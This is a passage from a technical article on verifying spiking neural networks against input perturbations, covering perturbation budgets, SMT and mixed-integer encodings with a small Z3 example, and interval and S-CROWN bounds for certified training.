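| Exact total of flips or steps | Inputs with flipped spikes | Inputs with shifted spikes, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,920 | 1,568 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7,681,240 | 1,229,312 | 6.2 |
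| 3 | 10,031,699,440 | 642,520,928 | 15.6 |

The ratio is close to (T/2)^Δ when Δ is much smaller than the number of pixels, because each flip can occur at any of T steps, while each one-step shift has only two possible directions.

The word "exact" in the table matters because both budgets allow changes of size at most Δ, but the search algorithm that Seong and colleagues print generates only shifts that total exactly Δ. Run as printed with Δ = 2, it would miss an attack that needs only one step, even though the budget allows it. Running it once for every total up to Δ fixes this.

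The perturbations within the frame budget can't be counted in the same way if pixel values are real numbers, because infinitely many values lie within ε of the original. If pixels are whole numbers and ε is 1, there are at most 7,840 ways to change a single pixel value in five frames of 784 pixels. If δ is 2 and both changes are in the same frame, the number rises to about 6.1 million.

### Is the temporal set exponentially smaller?

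Seong and colleagues present a theorem that the set of shifted inputs is exponentially smaller than the set of flipped ones when T is at least 8. They use it to explain why temporal encoding should make verification faster.

They write the budget as Δ = αTN, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. For flips, they estimate the number of altered inputs as at most (NT)^Δ/Δ!, up to a constant. For shifts, they first count the ways to divide Δ among N neurons, which they estimate as N^Δ/Δ!, and then multiply by a limit on the choices of shift within each division, (1 + 2Δ/N)^N. Dividing the estimate for flips by the one for shifts gives

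f = T^Δ / (1 + 2Δ/N)^N.

When α is zero, f is 1. To see how it grows, they take the derivative of its logarithm with respect to α:

NT·[ln T − 2/(1 + 2αT)].

The subtracted fraction is at most 2, so the derivative is positive for every α if ln T is greater than 2. This holds when T exceeds e², or about 7.39, so the smallest whole number that satisfies the condition is 8.

The calculus is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because both estimates are upper limits and the ratio of two upper limits does not bound the ratio of the true numbers. If one room holds at most 100 people and another at most ten, the larger room may still contain fewer people than the smaller one. A proof would need a lower limit on the number of flipped inputs and an upper limit on the number of shifted ones.

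Counting directly shows how far f can be from the truth. For 784 input neurons and changes of exactly Δ:

| T | Δ | f | Ratio by direct count, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.46 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.09 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.18 | 16.0 |

With five steps, temporal encoding allows fewer altered inputs, but f is below 1, which would mean that it allows more. The error comes from (1 + 2Δ/N)^N, which is close to e^(2Δ) for small budgets. This term multiplies the estimate by about 7.39 for each step of shift, although the two possible directions justify a factor of only 2. The condition that T must be at least 8 results from this loose estimate. For small budgets and many inputs, there are already fewer possible shifts than flips when T is 3.

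For five steps, Seong and colleagues calculate that with N = 10, flips outnumber shifts only once Δ reaches about 2.5. But N in their lemma is the number of input neurons, which is 784 in their MNIST networks. Some of those networks have ten hidden neurons. Even with ten inputs, there are 50 possible single flips and at most 20 possible single shifts.

At the other extreme, an unlimited budget lets the attacker choose any input. With N inputs and T time steps, there are 2^(NT) possible spike trains but only T^N sets of spike times. For 784 pixels and five steps, these are roughly 10¹¹⁸⁰ and 10⁵⁴⁸. The ratio is (2^T/T)^N, which grows exponentially with N for any T. So the theorem is right about which count is larger, even with fewer than eight steps.

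The advantage is much smaller at Δ = 1, the budget that Seong and colleagues mostly tested. The ratio there is about T/2, regardless of the number of inputs. A factor of 2.5 cannot by itself explain the much larger gaps in solver time that they report for some networks.

The comparison also assumes that one flip and a one-step shift are equally serious. Seong and colleagues argue that they nearly are, if the share of steps with a spike estimates a pixel's brightness. Over five steps, one flip changes that estimate by 0.2, and a one-step shift changes brightness by about 0.25. The argument is therefore reasonable for images, but it is weaker for event data, where spike timing may carry information unrelated to brightness.

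### Why a verdict does not carry over

A classifier can be robust under one perturbation budget but not under another. For example, a toy classifier might output "yes" if at least four spikes arrive during the run. If exactly four arrive, shifting them within the run can't change the output because the total stays the same, but deleting one changes the output to "no".

The second answers "yes" if more spikes arrive in the first half of the run than in the second. Given three early spikes and one late one, it withstands any single flip, because the early spikes still outnumber the late ones by at least three to two or two to one. But if one early spike is next to the boundary between the halves, moving it one step later leaves two spikes in each half, and the answer changes.

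Moving a spike takes two flips, one to delete it and one to add it at its new position. A total shift of Δ moves at most Δ spikes, so a network that withstands 2Δ flips on a given spike train also withstands every total shift of Δ on that train. Proving shift robustness this way is inefficient. For 784 pixels and five steps, it means covering about 7.7 million flipped trains to account for at most 1,568 single shifts. The converse fails because no number of shifts can delete a spike.

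The frame budget does not automatically cover either of the other two. If each frame contains the zeros and ones of one time step, a single shift changes two frames, so Δ = 1 excludes it. Flipping three pixels in one frame requires Δ = 1 and δ = 3, whereas flipping them in three different frames requires Δ = 3 and δ = 1.

All three budgets also assume that the network itself is intact. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* describes attackers who disturb the power supply of a chip with analog neurons or aim a laser at the chip. These attacks can change the neurons' thresholds and the size of their spikes without altering the input. To cover such an attack, the formula would have to treat the threshold as a bounded variable instead of a constant.

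### When the encoder is random

When an image is rate-encoded, a verification result covers only one sampled spike train and its neighbours. Another train sampled from the same image may lie far outside that neighbourhood.

If a pixel of brightness 0.8 spikes with probability 0.8 at each step, two independent draws differ at a given step with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. An image with 100 such pixels has 500 positions over five steps, so two draws from it differ by 160 flips on average. A proof for Δ = 1 will therefore almost never cover the next draw from the same image, even if the image is unchanged.

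One could ask the verifier to cover every train that the encoder might produce. But any pixel that is neither fully black nor fully white can give any pattern of spikes, including none at all and one at every step. A network would have to ignore those pixels almost completely to pass. The more sensible property is about probability: for every image x within an image budget, the network should choose the original class c with probability at least 1 − η,

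P(N(E(x)) = c) ≥ 1 − η,

where E is the random encoder and η is the error rate that the designer will accept. An ordinary SMT query gives a yes or no about individual inputs and does not calculate such probabilities.

Fixing the spike train can also make a network look weaker than it is. Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, identify the noise from rate encoding as a key reason why rate-encoded networks resist attack better than networks that receive pixel values directly. An attacker who alters the image cannot know which spikes the encoder will draw. Under the flip budget, however, the attacker sees the train before choosing what to flip.

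Temporal encoding is not random, so a verdict on an image's spike times holds whenever that image appears.

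## Writing a spiking network as SMT constraints

The network's equations make up most of the solver query, and researchers have written them in two ways. One gives each neuron a Boolean variable at every time step and suits rate encoding. The other records only the time of each neuron's first spike and suits temporal encoding.

### A yes-or-no variable at every step

*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* took the first approach and demonstrated it on MNIST and on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Das notes that its formulas are quantifier-free, which means they contain no "for every" or "there exists". They don't need "there exists" because the solver already searches for values that make the formula true.

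For each neuron i and step t, the approach needs the potential before the threshold test, vᵢ(t), the potential after the reset, uᵢ(t), and a spike bit, sᵢ(t). Each input neuron needs only a spike bit per step. The constraints below express the approach for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and are not a copy of the paper's own list:

- Start: uᵢ(0) = 0.
- Integration: vᵢ(t) = β·uᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ·sⱼ(t) + cᵢ, where j runs over the neurons that feed neuron i.
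- Threshold and spike: sᵢ(t) = 1 exactly when vᵢ(t) ≥ θᵢ.
- Reset: uᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) − θᵢ·sᵢ(t).
- Flip budget: (original spikes that are now missing) + (new spikes) ≤ Δ.
- Changed decision: for at least one class k other than the original class c, Σₜ sₖ(t) ≥ Σₜ s꜀(t).

The original spike train is a constant, so the flip budget can be written without absolute values. A position that held a spike contributes 1 minus its new bit, and an empty position contributes its new bit. The last constraint counts a tie as a successful attack. Replacing "≥" with ">" would keep the original class in a tie.

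Only the threshold constraint forces the solver to choose between cases inside the network. Once the solver has fixed every spike bit, the potentials follow from linear equations.

Most changes to the neuron model affect one line of the encoding. A hard reset to zero makes uᵢ(t) equal 0 after a spike and vᵢ(t) otherwise. If a neuron spikes only when its potential strictly exceeds the threshold, ">" replaces "≥". Sigma-delta neurons send real-valued changes, so they need a separate encoding.

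A delay between neurons takes more care to encode. In Seong and colleagues' general definition, a neuron that reaches its threshold at one step both sends its spike and resets one step later. Suppose a neuron with threshold 1 and no leak receives 0.6 at steps 1, 2 and 3. Without a delay, it spikes once, at step 2. With the delay, its potential reaches 1.2 at step 2 and 1.8 at step 3, because the third input arrives before the first reset subtracts the threshold, so the neuron spikes at steps 3 and 4. An encoding that delayed the spike but not the reset would produce one spike instead of two.

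### The threshold in a mixed-integer program

Gupta and colleagues, including three of the 2023 paper's four authors, published a closely related encoding for controllers. The threshold is harder to encode there because the neurons can send spikes of any whole-number size and standard MILP constraints contain no "if" or "or".

They first divide each neuron's weighted input by its threshold, so that one unit of potential always equals one threshold. Let z be the potential after the leak and the new input. Four inequalities then replace a negative potential with zero, using a yes-or-no variable q and a large constant M:

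r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z + M·q, r ≤ M·(1 − q)

If q = 0, the first and third inequalities give r = z. If q = 1, the second and fourth give r = 0. A potential of 1.2 is possible only with q = 0, and a potential of −0.3 only with q = 1. Two more inequalities round r down to the spike size A, which must be a whole number:

A ≤ r and A + 1 ≥ r + ε

The reset then subtracts A from z, so a negative potential carries over to the next step even though the neuron sent nothing.

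Either constant can make the solver miss a real violation. If M is 1 and the potential is 1.2, neither value of q satisfies the inequalities, so the solver discards every input that leads to that potential, including any that would break the safety rule. Gupta and colleagues give M as +∞, but a program needs a finite number at least as large as any potential the neuron can reach. An interval bound can provide that number.

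The term ε determines the spike size when the potential is a whole number. With ε = 0 and r = 2, the spike size could be 1 or 2. With ε = 0.01, only 2 remains, but a potential of 1.995 now has no solution, because the first inequality limits A to 1 and the second requires at least 1.005. Setting ε to zero is safer for a proof, because it may cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation.

An SMT solver avoids both problems, because it accepts "if" and strict inequalities directly.

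### One neuron in Z3

As an example, a neuron has threshold 1, no leak and reset by subtraction. Input A has weight 0.6 and spikes at steps 1, 2 and 3. Input B has weight −0.5 and does not spike. The attacker may flip at most one of the six input bits. On the unaltered input, the potential before each threshold test is 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8, so the neuron spikes only at step 2.

The following Python program gives the whole problem to Z3:

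```python
from z3 import *

A1, A2, A3 = Bools("A1 A2 A3")    # spikes of input A
B1, B2, B3 = Bools("B1 B2 B3")    # spikes of input B
s1, s2, s3 = Bools("s1 s2 s3")    # output spikes
v1, v2, v3 = Reals("v1 v2 v3")    # potential before the threshold test
u1, u2 = Reals("u1 u2")           # potential after the reset

def weighted(spike, weight):
    return If(spike, weight, Q(0, 1))

a, b, theta = Q(3, 5), Q(-1, 2), Q(1, 1)
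net = Solver()

# integration
net.add(v1 == weighted(A1, a) + weighted(B1, b))
net.add(v2 == u1 + weighted(A2, a) + weighted(B2, b))
net.add(v3 == u2 + weighted(A3, a) + weighted(B3, b))

# threshold and spike
net.add(s1 == (v1 >= theta), s2 == (v2 >= theta), s3 == (v3 >= theta))

# reset
net.add(u1 == v1 - weighted(s1, theta))
net.add(u2 == v2 - weighted(s2, theta))

# budget: at most one missing A spike or added B spike
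net.add(AtMost(Not(A1), Not(A2), Not(A3), B1, B2, B3, 1))

# Can the attacker silence the neuron?
net.push()
net.add(Not(Or(s1, s2, s3)))
print(net.check())                # unsat
net.pop()

# Can the attacker remove the spike at step 2?
net.push()
net.add(Not(s2))
print(net.check())                # sat
print(net.model())                # the attack
net.pop()
```

`Q(3, 5)` is the exact fraction 3/5. The commands `push` and `pop` add a query and then remove it, so both queries use the same network and budget.

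The first property is "the neuron spikes at least once". Its negation is UNSAT, so no single flip can silence the neuron. The second property is "the neuron spikes at step 2", and its negation is SAT, so an attack exists. With only seven allowed inputs, one can check both answers by hand:

| Flipped bit | v at step 1 | v at step 2 | v at step 3 | Output spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | step 2 |
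| A at step 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | step 3 |
| A at step 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | step 3 |
| A at step 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | step 2 |
| B at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | step 3 |
| B at step 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | step 3 |
| B at step 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | step 2 |

Every input produces exactly one output spike, at step 2 or step 3. Four attacks delay the spike, and Z3 returns one of them, depending on its search. Adding a constraint that forbids each attack found and rerunning Z3 finds the other three, and the fifth query returns UNSAT because none remain.

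The first result also has a short proof. If the neuron never spikes, it never resets, so its potential at step 3 is the sum of all its weighted input. That sum is 1.8 without an attack, 1.2 after one deletion and 1.3 after one addition. All three exceed the threshold, which contradicts the assumption that the neuron never spikes.

The readout determines whether the delay matters. Suppose there is only one other output neuron, and it never spikes. Under the rate readout, this neuron has one spike to the other's zero on all seven inputs, so the decision is robust. Under the first-spike readout that Seong and colleagues use, a neuron that never spikes is treated as spiking at the last step, so the four attacks that delay the spike to step 3 produce a tie and succeed.

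The UNSAT result also depends on the flip limit and the absence of a leak. If the last number in the `AtMost` line is 2, the first query becomes SAT, and 14 of the 15 ways to flip exactly two bits silence the neuron. Adding a leak has a similar effect. With β = 0.5, the unaltered neuron spikes at step 3, where its potential is 1.05. Deleting A's first spike gives potentials of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, so the neuron stays silent.

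### How the solver splits the problem

One part of a solver such as Z3 chooses yes-or-no values, and another checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all hold. If they can't, the solver identifies the conflicting choices and adds a constraint that forbids that combination, so it doesn't have to run through the seven inputs one by one.

The second query begins with s2 = no, so v2 must be below 1. From there, the search might go like this:

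1. The solver tries s1 = yes, which requires v1 to be at least 1. The inputs at step 1 can contribute at most 0.6, so it records that s1 must be no. This removes four of the eight possible output patterns.
2. It tries the original bits for steps 1 and 2. They give v2 = 1.2, which clashes with v2 < 1, so it records that at least one of those four bits must change.
3. It deletes A's spike at step 1. The budget now fixes the other five input bits, and the equations give v2 = 0.6 and v3 = 1.2. Everything is consistent with s3 = yes, so the answer is SAT.

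The first clash was useful because it ruled out s1 = yes for every input. In an image classifier, a hidden neuron may receive 784 small contributions, and a clash may depend on many of them. The recorded constraint then excludes few other combinations, so the solver has to keep searching.

Each added time step makes the search harder. If the solver reverses its decision about whether a neuron spikes at step 1, it may have to revisit that neuron at every later step, along with all the neurons that receive its output.

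### One spike time per neuron

With temporal encoding, Seong and colleagues replace the row of spike bits with a whole number s, the neuron's first spike time. They number the steps from 0 to T − 1 and the layers from 0, the input layer, to L, the output layer. A spike takes τ steps to reach the next layer, and they set τ to 1. For a neuron in layer l, their constraints are:

- ξ1, the range of spike times: τ·l ≤ s ≤ T − 1.
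- ξ2, the starting potential: p(0) = 0.
- ξ3, the potential: for t from 1 to T − 1, p(t) is the sum of the weights from all neurons in the previous layer that have spiked by step t.
- ξ4, the already-fired flag: a(t) is true exactly when p reached θ at some step before t.
- ξ5, the first spike: for t from τ·l to T − 2, s = t exactly when a(t − τ) is false and p(t − τ) ≥ θ.
- ξ6, the forced spike: s = T − 1 exactly when a(T − 1 − τ) is false.

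Two constraints apply to whole layers:

- ξ7, the shift budget: the input spikes move by at most Δ steps in total.
- ξ8, the decision: every other output neuron spikes strictly later than the predicted class's neuron.

The query asks whether ξ1 to ξ7 can hold while ξ8 fails.

This list has no reset because only the first spike counts. The potential can keep accumulating after that spike, and the flag stops later threshold crossings from changing s. The list also has no leak, because Seong and colleagues use plain integrate-and-fire neurons. Adding a leak would preserve linearity, since each spike's weight would shrink by a known factor at each step after it arrives.

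A neuron in the first hidden layer with two inputs shows the constraints at work. Input C spikes at step 1 and input D at step 2, both with weight 0.6. The threshold is 1 and the run has five steps. The potential is 0 at step 0, 0.6 at step 1 and 1.2 from step 2 onward. It reaches the threshold at step 2, so the spike arrives one step later and s = 3. For this neuron, ξ4 to ξ6 reduce to a chain of two tests, which can go into Z3 with the `weighted` function from the earlier program:

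```python
C, D, s = Ints("C D s")
p1, p2 = Reals("p1 p2")
first = Solver()

first.add(C >= 0, C <= 4, D >= 0, D <= 4)
first.add(p1 == weighted(C <= 1, Q(3, 5)) + weighted(D <= 1, Q(3, 5)))
first.add(p2 == weighted(C <= 2, Q(3, 5)) + weighted(D <= 2, Q(3, 5)))
first.add(s == If(p1 >= 1, 2, If(p2 >= 1, 3, 4)))

# total shift of at most one step
first.add(If(C >= 1, C - 1, 1 - C) + If(D >= 2, D - 2, 2 - D) <= 1)
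```

A budget of one step allows five inputs. Moving C in either direction leaves s at 3. Moving D one step earlier changes s to 2, and moving it one step later changes s to 4.

The program keeps C and D within the run, but ξ1 does not limit the input layer this way. As printed, the constraints would let an attacker push a spike from the last step past the end of the run. This is harmless here because the potential at the last step never affects any spike time. For the same reason, a hidden neuron's forced spike at the last step cannot influence the next layer.

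A more serious mismatch would arise if hidden neurons could spike again. Seong and colleagues write that they can, but ξ3 counts each neuron only once. If a hidden neuron connected to an output neuron with weight 0.6 spiked twice, the output neuron's real potential would be 1.2, but the formula would give 0.6. In their conclusion, they describe neurons restricted to a single spike, and the encoding is correct for such networks.

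### What five time steps leave out

Seong and colleagues mostly verified networks with one hidden layer and five steps. In these networks, the printed constraints allow an output neuron to spike only at step 3 or step 4. Because ξ2 sets every potential to zero at step 0, a hidden neuron can first reach its threshold at step 1 and spike at step 2, so an output neuron can spike at step 3 at the earliest. The constraints also assign step 4 to neurons that never spike.

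An output neuron spikes at step 3 only if the hidden neurons that spiked at step 2 bring it to its threshold. Whether a hidden neuron spikes at step 2 depends only on which pixels had spiked by step 1, so later input doesn't affect the decision. A one-step shift can therefore change the decision only if it moves a pixel's spike between steps 1 and 2.

Black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, spike at step 4, so with Δ = 1 the attacker gains nothing by moving them. The experiments' code may treat step 0 differently. If inputs at step 0 took effect at once, shifts between steps 0 and 1 would matter too, but shifts of black pixels still would not. A "robust" verdict at five steps therefore covers far fewer distinct attacks than the 1,568 single shifts the budget appears to allow.

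With more steps, later input spikes have time to reach the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the decision can depend on input spikes up to step T − 4, counting from 0. That covers the first five steps of an eight-step run, compared with the first two of a five-step run.

### How the choices multiply

The formulas themselves grow only linearly with the number of steps and the number of hidden neurons. For an MNIST classifier with ten hidden neurons and five steps, the yes-or-no encoding needs 784 weighted inputs for each hidden neuron at each step, or 39,200 in all.

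Over T steps, H hidden neurons and ten output neurons have (H + 10)·T spike bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible spike patterns. The first-spike encoding, as printed, allows only T − 2 possible spike times for each hidden neuron and T − 3 for each output neuron.

| Hidden neurons | Steps | Input bits | Spike bits in the network | Patterns of spike bits | Patterns of first-spike times |
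|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3,920 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 5 | 3,920 | 150 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 8 | 6,272 | 240 | 1.8 × 10⁷² | 3.6 × 10²² |

Most of these patterns never occur. The network's equations determine every spike from the input, so each allowed input produces only one pattern. With five steps and at most one flip, there are 3,921 allowed inputs, including the original, regardless of the number of hidden neurons. The problem is still hard for the solver because it may explore partial patterns that no allowed input can produce before it finds the contradiction that excludes them.

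The counts are therefore a poor guide to running time. For first-spike times, they grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons but only polynomially with the number of steps. Seong and colleagues, however, observed that solver time rose exponentially with the number of steps, while its growth with the number of hidden neurons did not look exponential. They attribute the rise to the solver's failure to narrow its search. This may be because each extra step adds a check on every pixel for whether it has spiked by then, as well as new threshold tests and flags for every neuron.

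## Deriving interval bounds for spiking neurons

Interval bounds can settle some yes-or-no choices before the solver starts. For a single weighted sum, the sign of each weight determines which end of the input's range to use for each bound. A neuron that runs for several steps also stores a potential, so its bounds at each step depend on those at the previous step.

### One neuron, one step

Suppose we know lower and upper limits for both the potential carried over, u(t−1), and the weighted input at step t. Multiplying the limits on u(t−1) by β and adding the corresponding limits on the input, plus any bias, gives a lower limit L and an upper limit H for v(t), the potential before the threshold test.

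Because s(t) never falls when v(t) rises, we can bound the spike by applying the threshold test to L and to H. The same method works for conventional neurons. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that an increasing function such as ReLU can be applied to both ends of the interval.

The reset is harder. The potential after it, u(t) = v(t) − θ·s(t), rises with v(t) up to the threshold, drops by θ, and then rises again, so the highest v(t) need not give the highest u(t). There are three cases:

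| Case | Condition | Spike | Potential after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot spike | H < θ | 0 | L to H |
| Must spike | L ≥ θ | 1 | L − θ to H − θ |
| May spike | L < θ ≤ H | 0 or 1 | min(L, 0) to max(θ, H − θ) |

In the last case, a neuron that doesn't spike keeps a potential of at least L and less than θ, while one that spikes keeps a potential between 0 and H − θ. The table gives the smallest interval that contains both ranges.

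The interval after the reset can be much wider than the one before it, whereas a ReLU never widens an interval. If the threshold is 1 and v(t) lies between 0.95 and 1.05, the potential after the reset is either between 0.95 and 1 or between 0 and 0.05. A single interval covering both ranges runs from 0 to 1, so the width has grown from 0.1 to 1. The threshold-neighbouring neurons that Wang and colleagues blame for weak robustness are therefore also the ones that loosen the bounds.

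### How uncertainty accumulates

The neuron from the Z3 program has threshold 1, no leak, and weights 0.6 for input A and −0.5 for input B. If the attacker may flip any number of input bits, the weighted input lies between −0.5 and 0.6 at each step.

| Step | Potential before reset | Case | Potential after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.6 | cannot spike | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.0 to 1.2 | may spike | −1.0 to just below 1 |
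| 3 | −1.5 to just below 1.6 | may spike | not needed |

The bounds show that the neuron does not spike at step 1, but they don't determine whether it spikes at step 2 or step 3, so they only guarantee a spike count between 0 and 2.

The neuron cannot spike twice. If it spikes at step 2, its potential was between 1.0 and 1.2, which leaves at most 0.2 after the reset and at most 0.8 at step 3, too low to spike again. The interval method allowed a second spike because it merged the two outcomes of step 2, combining the spike from one with the high leftover potential from the other. Keeping the outcomes separate would rule it out, but each step where the bounds allow both outcomes can double the number of cases. An SMT solver already splits cases this way, but only where it needs to.

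A leak tightens the bounds because it shrinks the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps along with the potential. With β = 0.5, the limits are −0.75 to 0.9 at step 2 and −0.875 to 1.05 at step 3, so it is undecided whether the neuron spikes only at step 3. Without resets, the interval would never grow beyond −1.0 to 1.2.

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes that interval bounds weaken exponentially through the layers of a conventional network because they omit the dependencies between neurons. In a spiking network, uncertainty passes between time steps as well as between layers.

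### Taking choices away from the solver

Each settled case fixes one spike bit and replaces the neuron's threshold test at that step with a plain equation. For the example, the following lines go into the earlier program:

```python
# step 1 cannot produce a spike, so nothing is reset
net.add(Not(s1), u1 == v1)

# limits on the later potentials
net.add(v2 >= -1, v2 <= Q(6, 5))
net.add(v3 >= Q(-3, 2), v3 < Q(8, 5))
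```

The first line can replace the threshold and reset constraints for step 1, leaving four possible output patterns instead of eight. This saves little time here, because Z3 ruled out the same patterns almost at once in the earlier walkthrough. In a network with 100 spike bits, fixing 40 of them would reduce the possible patterns from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁸, though the reduction in patterns is a poor predictor of the time saved.

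The limits also give mixed-integer programs a finite value for the constant M. The example neuron would have the same limits as in the table with the whole-number spikes that Gupta and colleagues use, so M = 1.6 would be enough. They derive no such limits for their hidden neurons.

They bound only the final output, using the solver. Asking Gurobi directly for the largest output often timed out, so they propose a limit, check whether any input exceeds it, and repeat until the gap between the highest output found and the lowest limit proved is at most 0.001. If a query times out, they treat the proposed limit as unproved, which is the safe choice. The search needs a proved limit to start from, but the printed algorithm tries only five candidates, each 0.01 higher than the last, and if all five fail, it treats the fifth as proved. The results are tight, but each limit tested requires a full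 verification query, whereas interval bounds take about as much work as running the network twice.

### Making the bounds count flips

The bounds so far ignore the perturbation budget, because separate intervals for the input bits cannot count flips.

A tighter lower bound starts with the weighted input on the original spike train and subtracts the Δ largest reductions that flips could cause. Deleting a spike with a positive weight reduces the weighted input by that weight, and adding a spike with a negative weight reduces it by the weight's absolute value. The upper bound instead adds the Δ largest increases. With one flip allowed, the example neuron's weighted input lies between 0 and 0.6 at each step, instead of between −0.5 and 0.6. But the calculation still allows the attacker a new flip at every step, and the bounds on the spike count remain 0 and 2.

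For this neuron, one can apply the budget to the whole run at once. Let I(t) be all the weighted input received up to and including step t, and n(t) the number of spikes sent by then. Each spike subtracts exactly one threshold, so

v(t) = I(t) − θ·n(t−1).

On the original input, I is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 at the three steps. A single flip can reduce I by at most 0.6 and cannot increase it, because A already spikes at every step and B never does.

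| Step | Cumulative input | Spikes sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1 |

A second spike would need a cumulative input of at least 2, but the input never exceeds 1.8. The lower limit of 1.2 guarantees at least one spike, as in the earlier proof, so the neuron spikes exactly once. The upper limit of 1.8 holds for any number of flips, so only the proof of at least one spike depends on the budget.

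The method extends to networks of these neurons. A neuron spikes at step t exactly when its cumulative input I(t) ≥ θ·(n(t−1) + 1), where n(t−1) is its spike count after the previous step, so raising the cumulative input at any step never lowers a later spike count. Applying this rule to the lowest cumulative inputs and then to the highest gives lower and upper bounds on the count at every step. The next layer's cumulative input is the weighted sum of those counts, and the calculation repeats. If the example neuron feeds an output neuron with weight 0.5, it contributes exactly 0.5 by the end of the run, whereas the step-by-step bounds would allow any contribution from 0 to 1.

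This shortcut works only if the neuron has no leak and resets by subtraction. With β = 0.5, deleting A's first spike stops the neuron from spiking, although the cumulative input is still 1.2. A leak can also cause the opposite error, because negative potential decays too. Weighted inputs of −1 and then 1.5 add up to 0.5, but with β = 0.5 they produce a potential of 1.0 and a spike.

The rule also fails for neurons with a hard reset to zero. Given weighted inputs of 1.8 and then 0.3, a neuron that subtracts the threshold spikes twice, while one that resets to zero spikes once. The upper bound on the spike count still holds under a hard reset, because each spike lowers the potential by at least the threshold, but the lower bound may be too high if it exceeds one.

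### Bounds on spike times

Temporal encoding needs bounds on when a neuron first spikes. Under Seong and colleagues' constraints, the potential at a given step is the sum of the weights of all inputs that have spiked by then. The earliest step at which the potential can reach the threshold is the first step at which the upper bound of this sum reaches it, and the latest is the first step at which the lower bound does.

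Their encoding's example neuron had inputs C and D, each with weight 0.6, originally spiking at steps 1 and 2. The threshold was 1, and the attacker could shift one spike by one step:

| Step | Potential |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

The potential first reaches the threshold between steps 1 and 3, and the spike follows one step later, between steps 2 and 4. The five allowed inputs produce exactly these three spike times, so the bounds are tight here. However, they don't rule out any of the possible spike times.

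Negative weights make spike times harder to bound, because an earlier spike from an inhibiting neuron delays the output. Bounding is simple when all weights are positive and time is continuous. *Polyhedral Geometry of Time-to-First-Spike Neural Networks* (2026) shows that in one such model, where each input spike raises the potential steadily from its arrival onward, the output times are a continuous, piecewise-linear function of the input times. A later input can only delay the output. If each input spike moves within its own limits, two runs of the network, one with every input spike as early as possible and one with every input spike as late as possible, give the exact range of every neuron's spike time. But few existing classifiers have only positive weights, because networks trained for accuracy normally use negative weights as well.

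### S-IBP and S-CROWN

The best-developed bounds for spiking networks come from two methods by Liang and colleagues. S-IBP passes intervals forward through the network, and S-CROWN then works backward from the output to recover some of the dependencies that the intervals lost.

Their neurons leak and reset to zero. At each step and in each layer, S-IBP makes three updates:

1. It bounds the weighted input. Neurons that must spike contribute their weights to both limits. Neurons that may spike add their positive weights to the upper limit and their negative weights to the lower one.
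2. It adds the leaked potential from the previous step and compares both limits with the threshold, which gives the three cases described earlier.
3. It bounds the potential after the reset. A neuron that cannot spike keeps its interval, one that must spike has a potential of exactly zero, and one that may spike gets the interval from min(L, 0) to θ.

One advantage of the hard reset for the verifier is that it removes all uncertainty about the potential of a neuron that must spike. If the potential lies between 1.3 and 1.9 and the threshold is 1, resetting to zero leaves 0, while subtracting the threshold leaves a value between 0.3 and 0.9.

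S-CROWN bounds each uncertain spike s from below and above with two straight lines. If the threshold θ is closer to H than to L, the lower line is s = 0 and the upper line rises from 0 at L to 1 at θ. Otherwise, the upper line is s = 1 and the lower line rises from 0 at θ to 1 at H. For the reset, S-CROWN limits the remaining potential to between (1 − s)·L and (1 − s)·θ. Both limits are zero when s = 1, so they keep the connection between the spike and the remaining potential that S-IBP drops.

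The example neuron shows the gain. Suppose it resets to zero, does not leak, and faces an attacker who may flip every bit. Its intervals at steps 2 and 3 are the same as before, so S-IBP allows two spikes. S-CROWN starts from the total, s(2) + s(3), and replaces one term at a time:

s(3) ≤ 0.4·v(3) + 0.6

v(3) ≤ (1 − s(2)) + 0.6

s(2) + s(3) ≤ 1.24 + 0.6·s(2)

s(2) ≤ 0.5·v(2) + 0.5 ≤ 1.1

The first and last lines come from the linear upper bounds on a spike, and the second comes from the reset and the maximum weighted input. Together they bound the total spike count by 1.9. The count must be an integer, so the neuron spikes at most once.

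In this calculation, S-CROWN's upper bound on s(2) is loose. It is 1.1, although a spike is never larger than 1, because the upper line keeps rising past the threshold. The plain interval is tighter for this one quantity.

In a full network, the backward pass ends with a linear formula in the input bits, which Liang and colleagues use to compute a lower bound on the output. If the lower bound on the difference between the correct class's output and each other class's output is positive, no input within the chosen limits can change the decision.

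### Training a network to have good bounds

Liang and colleagues built these methods for certified training, which improves a provable bound instead of only the accuracy on sample inputs. They adapted CROWN-IBP, which *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced for conventional networks. It combines a fast forward pass that computes interval bounds with a backward pass that computes tighter linear bounds. Used alone, interval bounds are very imprecise early in training, while linear bounds take a lot of computation and, at large perturbations, constrain the network so much that its accuracy suffers.

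The spiking version uses the S-CROWN lower bound as its training objective. The perturbation ε starts at zero and grows for 250 epochs (passes through the training data), then stays constant for 50 more. Ordinary training takes 80 epochs.

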